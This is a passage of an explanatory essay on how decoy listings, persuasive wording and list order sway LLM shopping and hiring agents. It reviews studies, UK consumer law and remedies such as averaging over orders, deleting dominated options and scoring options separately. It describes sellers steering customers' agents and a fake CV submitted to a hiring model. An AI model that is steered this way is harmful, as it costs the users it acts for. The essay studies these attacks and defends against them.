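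The effects were also weaker on real Amazon listings, which are longer and already full of sales language. Social proof still more than doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rates for three laptops, from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13% and 12% to 32%.

*Bias Beware* includes a technique called the decoy effect, but it does not add an inferior listing as a decoy. The marketing experts' version adds a sentence to the target product's description claiming that similarly priced products have fewer features. Its inconsistent results therefore do not show whether adding an inferior listing would work.

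Rewording a listing has practical advantages over adding a decoy. The seller needs no information about rivals, does not depend on the platform to show two listings together, and can test different wordings on the model beforehand. However, people and models read the same listing, and a low-stock warning that attracts people may put off an agent. A decoy avoids this conflict in settings where it works on both, so a menu designed to steer people could also steer their agents, even if the seller never considered the agents.

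### Decoys on a broadband menu

Some companies already sell from menus like this. In its study *Decoy offers and consumer choice*, the British consumer organisation Which? reports that in August 2023 the broadband provider Plusnet offered two packages that were identical except that one was slower. The slower package was a dominated option, whether or not Plusnet intended it as a decoy.

Which? then tested the effect on 4,036 people in 2024. Participants first chose between pairs of broadband packages until the researchers had found the speed and price they preferred. That package became the competitor, and the next fastest one, which most participants had just turned down, became the target. In the second stage, participants saw both packages again with a decoy of intermediate speed. The decoy cost either the same as the target, making it a dominated decoy, or £1 a month less, making it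 what Which? calls a close decoy. Half the participants saw three packages and half saw five.

Which? found that participants switched to the target in 17% of choices, excluding people who had already chosen the fastest package or had answered unusually quickly or slowly. The rate was 24% with three packages and a dominated decoy, and 11% with five packages and a close decoy. Switching would cost a customer between £36 and £120 a year.

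The decoy probably did not cause all of this switching. No group chose again without a decoy, so we cannot tell how many people would have changed their minds anyway. In the lists of three, the participant's original choice was also the cheapest, so anyone who switched chose a more expensive package. Participants' initial preferences were not very firm, since the pair they happened to see first influenced the speed they settled on. The 17% is better treated as an upper estimate of the decoy's effect in this task.

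The difference between the two decoys is also hard to interpret. Almost twice as many people chose the close decoy as the dominated one, and some who chose the close decoy might otherwise have chosen the target. The close decoy still matters for regulation, because a company could avoid a ban on dominated options by taking £1 off the decoy's price.

The CMA's 2022 *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* lists decoys among the practices that researchers usually or almost always consider harmful. The CMA attributes this classification to the academic literature, although Which? presents it as the regulator's own conclusion, and the CMA's discussion paper states that it is not guidance on the law. The review gives the evidence three stars out of five, the rating for results from controlled trials of reasonable size. The field experiment on flights and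 the study of wine purchases suggest that decoys have little effect in much of ordinary shopping.

### Do the rules cover decoys aimed at software?

British consumer law had no specific ban on decoys when Which? published its study. Schedule 20 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists practices that are always unfair, and Which? proposed adding dominated decoys to it. Otherwise, an enforcer would have to rely on general rules against misleading actions, misleading omissions and a lack of professional diligence, which Which? expects to be difficult because those rules involve subjective tests. Unlike a made-up popularity claim, an accurately described decoy contains no false statement. The CMA has already investigated false scarcity claims by hotel booking sites and ticket resellers.

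The CMA wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make decisions, and that an AI agent which misleads consumers and harms their economic interests is likely to break the law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is guidance for businesses that use agents themselves, for example to answer queries or recommend products. A seller that steers a customer's own agent is a different case, because the seller is misleading the agent.

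The general principle could plausibly extend to that case, because the customer still pays for a worse deal and the CMA stresses the effect on consumers' decisions rather than the technology involved. It is harder to say whether a menu is unfair if it would influence a person's agent but not the person. A regulator could at least test for that influence by giving the same agent the menu with and without the suspected decoy. The result might change with the next version of the model, which makes it difficult to say what a seller should have known.

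Competition law is poorly suited to preventing this kind of steering because it normally requires evidence of coordination, and the platform and sellers Affonso describes never coordinate. Affonso suggests making platforms liable for designs that let others exploit agents, and requiring disclosure when an agent sees different information from a human shopper. The disclosure rule would not apply to a decoy shown to both the agent and the shopper.

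Consumer law would not protect an employer when an applicant submits a fake second CV to its hiring model, because the employer is not acting as a consumer. The employer's complaint would be that the applicant invented a candidate, whether or not the fake CV changed the model's choice.

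## What reduces the effects

Reordering a list to reduce position effects may not reduce decoy or compromise effects, because the list still contains the same options.

| Remedy | Position | Decoy | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | Reduces it | No help | No help |
| Deleting dominated options | No help | Removes decoys that software can detect | No help |
| More reasoning | Helps mainly when there is a correct answer | Unknown | Unknown |
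| Stating the user's priorities | Leaves fewer close choices for order to decide | Same, but the effect can persist | Removes one good reason for choosing the middle |
| Scoring each option in its own prompt | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |

The last remedy looks like the obvious winner, but it makes a model worse at finding the best option.

### Averaging over orders

Software can ask a model the same question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. Covering every order takes 2 runs for two options, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. Rotation moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until every option has occupied every position once, so eight options need only eight runs.

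In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rotation on 11 language models that sorted texts into 20 categories. Without rotation, reversing the list of categories changed the answer for 33% of the texts. Rotation reduced this rate to 14% for banking queries and 18% for newsgroup posts, and raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively.

Rotation would remove the effect completely if each position added a fixed bonus to an option's score. Let c(i) be the score of option i without any bonus, b(j) the bonus for position j, and Z(t) the total that makes the probabilities in run t add up to one. When option i is in position j:

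log p(i, t) = c(i) + b(j) − log Z(t)

Over a full set of rotations, each option gets each position's bonus once, so the bonuses add the same amount to every option's average log-probability, and the differences between these averages depend only on c(i). *BayesBench* (2026) averages probabilities instead, which cancels the bias exactly only if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability. Some answers still changed in Zhang and colleagues' test, which shows that real position effects are more complicated than a fixed bonus.

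Rotation barely changes which options are neighbours. If a website lists a decoy directly after its target, the decoy still follows the target in seven of the eight rotations. In the eighth, the decoy comes first and the target last. The model never sees the decoy directly before the target, so any effect of that arrangement goes unmeasured.

Adding the eight rotations of the reversed list brings the total to 16 runs and places each option in a pair ahead of the other equally often. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses this design for lists of possible scores. However, the same options are still next to each other in most runs, and only a wider selection of orders changes that. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested models that answer questions about audio and found that a majority vote over all orders was more accurate than one over rotations alone.

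Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the same set always produces the same prompts, but they did not measure the benefit. Sorting would make the answer repeatable and stop a platform from influencing it through page order, but it would not make the answer neutral. A seller might even choose a product name that sorts next to a weaker rival.

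The other problem is the computation that averaging requires. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers shifted further towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, so longer lists need averaging most and also take the most computation to average. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of runs by stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead. With one model, this took an average of 10.6 runs instead of 18 on one task and 9.0 instead of 20 on another, and they could show with 95% confidence that the answer would differ from the full average less than 1% of the time. A second model did not meet that standard on either task.

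A shopping service could instead shuffle the list once for each user, at no extra cost. No seller would then have a lasting advantage from its position, but position would still influence what the model recommended to each user.

Developers can also train a model to be consistent, which requires extra computation during training instead of at each question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for giving the same answer to several orderings of a question. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) offers a way to vote over orders with less computation, and a light form of tuning for models that answer only once. A model trained to be consistent can still respond to a decoy if it does so in every order. Valkanova and Yordanov still found a decoy effect after averaging over all six orders of their job candidates.

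None of these methods helps an agent that accepts the first offer it receives, because software can reorder the offers only after the agent has collected them.

### Deleting dominated options

Software can remove ordinary decoys before the model sees the list:

1. Delete every option that the user cannot actually have.
2. Compare each remaining pair on every attribute that matters to the user.
3. Delete an option if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

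Of the five beers in the first example, step 1 deletes the sold-out one, which cost $1.60 and was rated 55. Step 3 deletes the $1.80 beer rated 40, because the other $1.80 beer has a higher rating. Three beers remain, at $1.80, $2.60 and $3.40, and none dominates another.

The order of the steps matters. If the software skipped step 1, it would eliminate the $1.80 beer rated 50, a good option for the shopper, because the sold-out beer is cheaper and rated higher.

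Eight options make only 28 pairs, so the procedure takes very little computation. It also guarantees that the decoy has no effect, which no prompt can do, because the model receives the same list it would have received without the decoy. A warning leaves the decoy in place, and Valkanova and Yordanov's warning made no reliable difference. Warnings can work against other influences. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), telling GPT-4o to guard against bias and put quality first recovered up to 21 percentage points of accuracy. But those tests used cues such as appeals to authority, which a model can disregard, whereas a decoy is another product with an accurate description.

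Deletion fails when the software can't establish dominance. If a listing has no rating, the software can't tell whether it is worse than its neighbour, and treating a missing rating as the lowest possible one would eliminate every new product. Brand, style and the wording of a CV have no agreed order from worse to better. A seller can also get around the strict rule by giving the decoy one trivial advantage, like the £1 discount on the close decoy in the Which? experiment. A looser rule that ignored small differences would delete that decoy, but also some products a careful buyer might prefer.

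Extreme options such as the $3.40 beer also remain, so a compromise effect is still possible. Deleting them too would be hard to justify, because some users want the cheapest or the best option.

An employer may want to interview three people, but the procedure would delete the second-best candidate if they were slightly worse than the best on every criterion. The software would instead have to pick one candidate, remove that person and run the procedure again on everyone else.

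### More reasoning

Li and colleagues found that long reasoning almost removed position effects on exam questions. Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop experiment had less encouraging results. Its 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices, each between two products. The agents ran on six models, a flagship and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort.

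In one condition the shop preselected a product, and in another it labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers swapped which product was favoured, so that agents unaffected by these nudges would choose the favoured product 50% of the time. With high reasoning, agents chose the preselected product less often (86%, down from 92%) but the product with the satisfaction label slightly more often (98%, up from 96%).

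These averages hide large differences between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning cut the choice of preselected products from 84% to 48%. That drop alone lowers the six-model average by 6 points, as much as the whole reported change. The clearest increase for the satisfaction label was in GPT-5.4-mini, from 91% to 99%. Following that label is not obviously a mistake, because high satisfaction is evidence of quality and the agents had little other information beyond a picture and a brief description.

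Neither the experiment nor *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) included decoys. Kraishan tested six other biases, including anchoring (being drawn towards a number mentioned earlier), in 12,350 calls to seven models. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and bias did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. Models did not always reason more when asked to; GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, but five is too few for a firm conclusion.

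The closest evidence on whether reasoning reduces the decoy effect comes from Sun and Li's traffic model, which often compared the target with the decoy in writing and still showed the effect. Reasoning may therefore be as likely to contribute to the effect as to correct it.

Order can also affect models that reason. In a small test with 20 sets of three products, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was 37 percentage points less likely to choose a product when it came first. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to pick the better of two research proposals, one of which contained a planted flaw. Some recent models chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was not just guessing, yet it failed to act on the flaw in the other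 order. Running both orders and comparing the explanations would reveal such cases, while a longer answer to a single order might not.

### Stating the user's priorities

When the user states clearly what they want, fewer choices are close, so a bias of the same strength changes far fewer decisions. Suppose the first position adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a product. If two products are otherwise equally likely to be chosen, this raises the first one's share from 50% to 62%. If the user's priorities already favour that product by 3 in log-odds, its share rises only from 95% to 97%.

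Models respond strongly to what they are told about a purchase. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, describing a purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary one raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. Saying the money came from a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%, even though the source of the money is weak evidence of how much quality the user wants. When a user states a priority directly, the model has less to infer from such details.

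General statements did not remove the decoy effect in the hiring experiment or the position bias in the mock shop, where the model still had to weigh one attribute against another.

A user can remove that step by giving an exact rate of exchange. Suppose a shopper will pay up to 5 cents for each extra point of a beer's rating. The $1.80 beer rated 50 is worth 250 cents to the shopper and costs 180, a gain of 70 cents. The gain is 90 cents for the $2.60 beer and 110 for the $3.40 beer, so the shopper should buy the most expensive one. At 3 cents a point, the cheapest beer ranks first. Ordinary software can do this calculation, and neither a decoy nor the order of the list can change the result. But few people know their own rate, and the calculation can include the taste of a beer or the tone of a cover letter only if someone first gives it a number.

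### Scoring each option separately

A language model can score each option in a separate prompt. Decoy and compromise effects then cannot occur, because the model sees no other options, and the order of the options cannot affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that a score can still depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. Listing them in the same order for every option should limit the harm to the ranking.

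The main drawback of asking about each option separately is lower accuracy. Rajput and colleagues replaced Jev's usual list of labels with a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then typically changed the ratio between two labels' scores by less than 2%. But the label with the highest score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the usual list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% for separate questions and 85% for the list. Ties between scores explained little of the difference.

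A likely reason is that several related labels can all fit a message. A model that judges them one at a time never has to decide which fits best. The same could happen with products, where eight decent laptops might all score 8 out of 10. The model also loses useful information about the market, such as whether $900 is expensive for a laptop of that quality.

Scoring options separately can reverse a model's preference. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When shown two gambles together, the models typically chose the safer one, but they put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. The post illustrates this with two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. It calls their expected values equal,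 but they are $240 and $280, so pricing the riskier lead higher is reasonable. Choosing the safer lead can also be reasonable for a business that needs steady work. Scoring options separately therefore doesn't simply recover the choice a model would have made without bias.

Comparing two options at a time is a middle course between showing a full list and scoring each option separately. With only two options in the prompt, there is no third to act as a decoy or an extreme, and running each pair in both orders balances position. Comparing eight options this way would take 56 runs. If the software first used separate scores to pick three finalists, comparing those would take only six. The comparisons might form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the software would need a rule for that case.

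### The person who reads the recommendation

When a person makes the final choice, their own reaction to the list can override the recommendation. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research and consulting organisation, tested whether AI advice reduces the decoy effect in people. It recruited 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States and asked them to choose a magazine subscription. Online access cost $59, and a bundle of print and online access cost $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

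One group had no AI. Another could click to consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third group had to send the chatbot a message before answering. The last group had to do the same with a version that asked questions to encourage reflection and did not give answers. The table shows the share of people who chose the cheap online subscription, calculated from BIT's regression estimates.

| Group | Without the decoy | With the decoy | Change in points |
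|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | −10 |
| Could consult the chatbot | 83% | 65% | −18 |
| Had to consult the chatbot | 85% | 55% | −30 |
| Had to consult the reflective chatbot | 81% | 64% | −17 |

BIT had expected AI advice to shrink the decoy effect, but the effect was three times as large among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. BIT's tests of the chatbot suggest why. Without the decoy, it could describe the $125 price as a trick to influence the buyer, which pushed people towards the cheap subscription. With the decoy, it could correctly identify the trick but still repeat the comparison that makes decoys work, and recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

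A fall in the cheap subscription's share is an imperfect measure of a decoy effect. In the group without AI, the decoy did not raise the bundle's share, so the people who left the cheap subscription must have chosen the decoy itself. Many people also dropped out when they had to use the chatbot, with completion rates of 70% for the compulsory chatbot and 65% for the reflective one, compared with 94% without AI. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly weaken or even reverse the result.

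The same chatbot did reduce other biases. When people had already paid for a hotel meeting room, the compulsory chatbot nearly halved the effect of that payment on whether they chose the hotel or a better, free room. That question has a right answer, whereas the choice between a cheap magazine and a fuller one depends on taste. Any benefit or harm seemed to end with the advice. In a later question about gym memberships, which everyone answered without AI, the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

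#### When an accurate shortlist leads to a worse purchase

In a mathematical model from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), better advice does not fully solve the problem. The model's AI assistant knows exactly how much each buyer values quality and shortlists the two best products for that buyer. The buyer then compares the two but gives too little weight to either price or quality, whichever differs proportionally less between them. Sellers account for both the shortlisting and the buyer's bias when they set prices.

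An example with invented prices shows how a buyer can lose. A premium product is worth $100 to the buyer, a mid-range one $70 and a basic one $20. When price stands out, the buyer counts only half of each product's worth.

| Product | Worth to the buyer | Price before AI | Price with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $100 | $45 | $42 |
| Mid-range | $70 | Not on the website | $25 |
| Basic | $20 | $8 | $7 |

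Before AI, the buyer sees only the premium and basic products. Price stands out, so the premium product seems to offer a gain of 50 − 45 = $5 and the basic one 10 − 8 = $2. The buyer chooses the premium product, for a true gain of $55. The assistant then correctly shortlists the premium and mid-range products, whose true gains are now $58 and $45. Price still stands out, and the apparent gains are 50 − 42 = $8 and 35 − 25 = $10. The buyer switches to the mid-range product and ends up $10 worse off than before, although the premium product was still the best choice and had become cheaper.

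Showing the basic product instead of the mid-range one would have helped this buyer. The apparent gains would then be $8 and $3, and the buyer would keep the premium product. A less accurate shortlist can lead to a better purchase, but an assistant that chose its shortlists this way would steer buyers just as a seller does with a decoy.

Guo and colleagues find that such losses can occur even when buyers as a group gain. They also consider an agent that picks the product itself and asks the buyer only to approve it. If prices stay the same, this avoids the harmful comparison, but sellers may respond by charging more, which can leave some buyers worse off. The result assumes that the agent always identifies the best product. An agent subject to position or decoy effects would replace the buyer's distorted comparison with its own.
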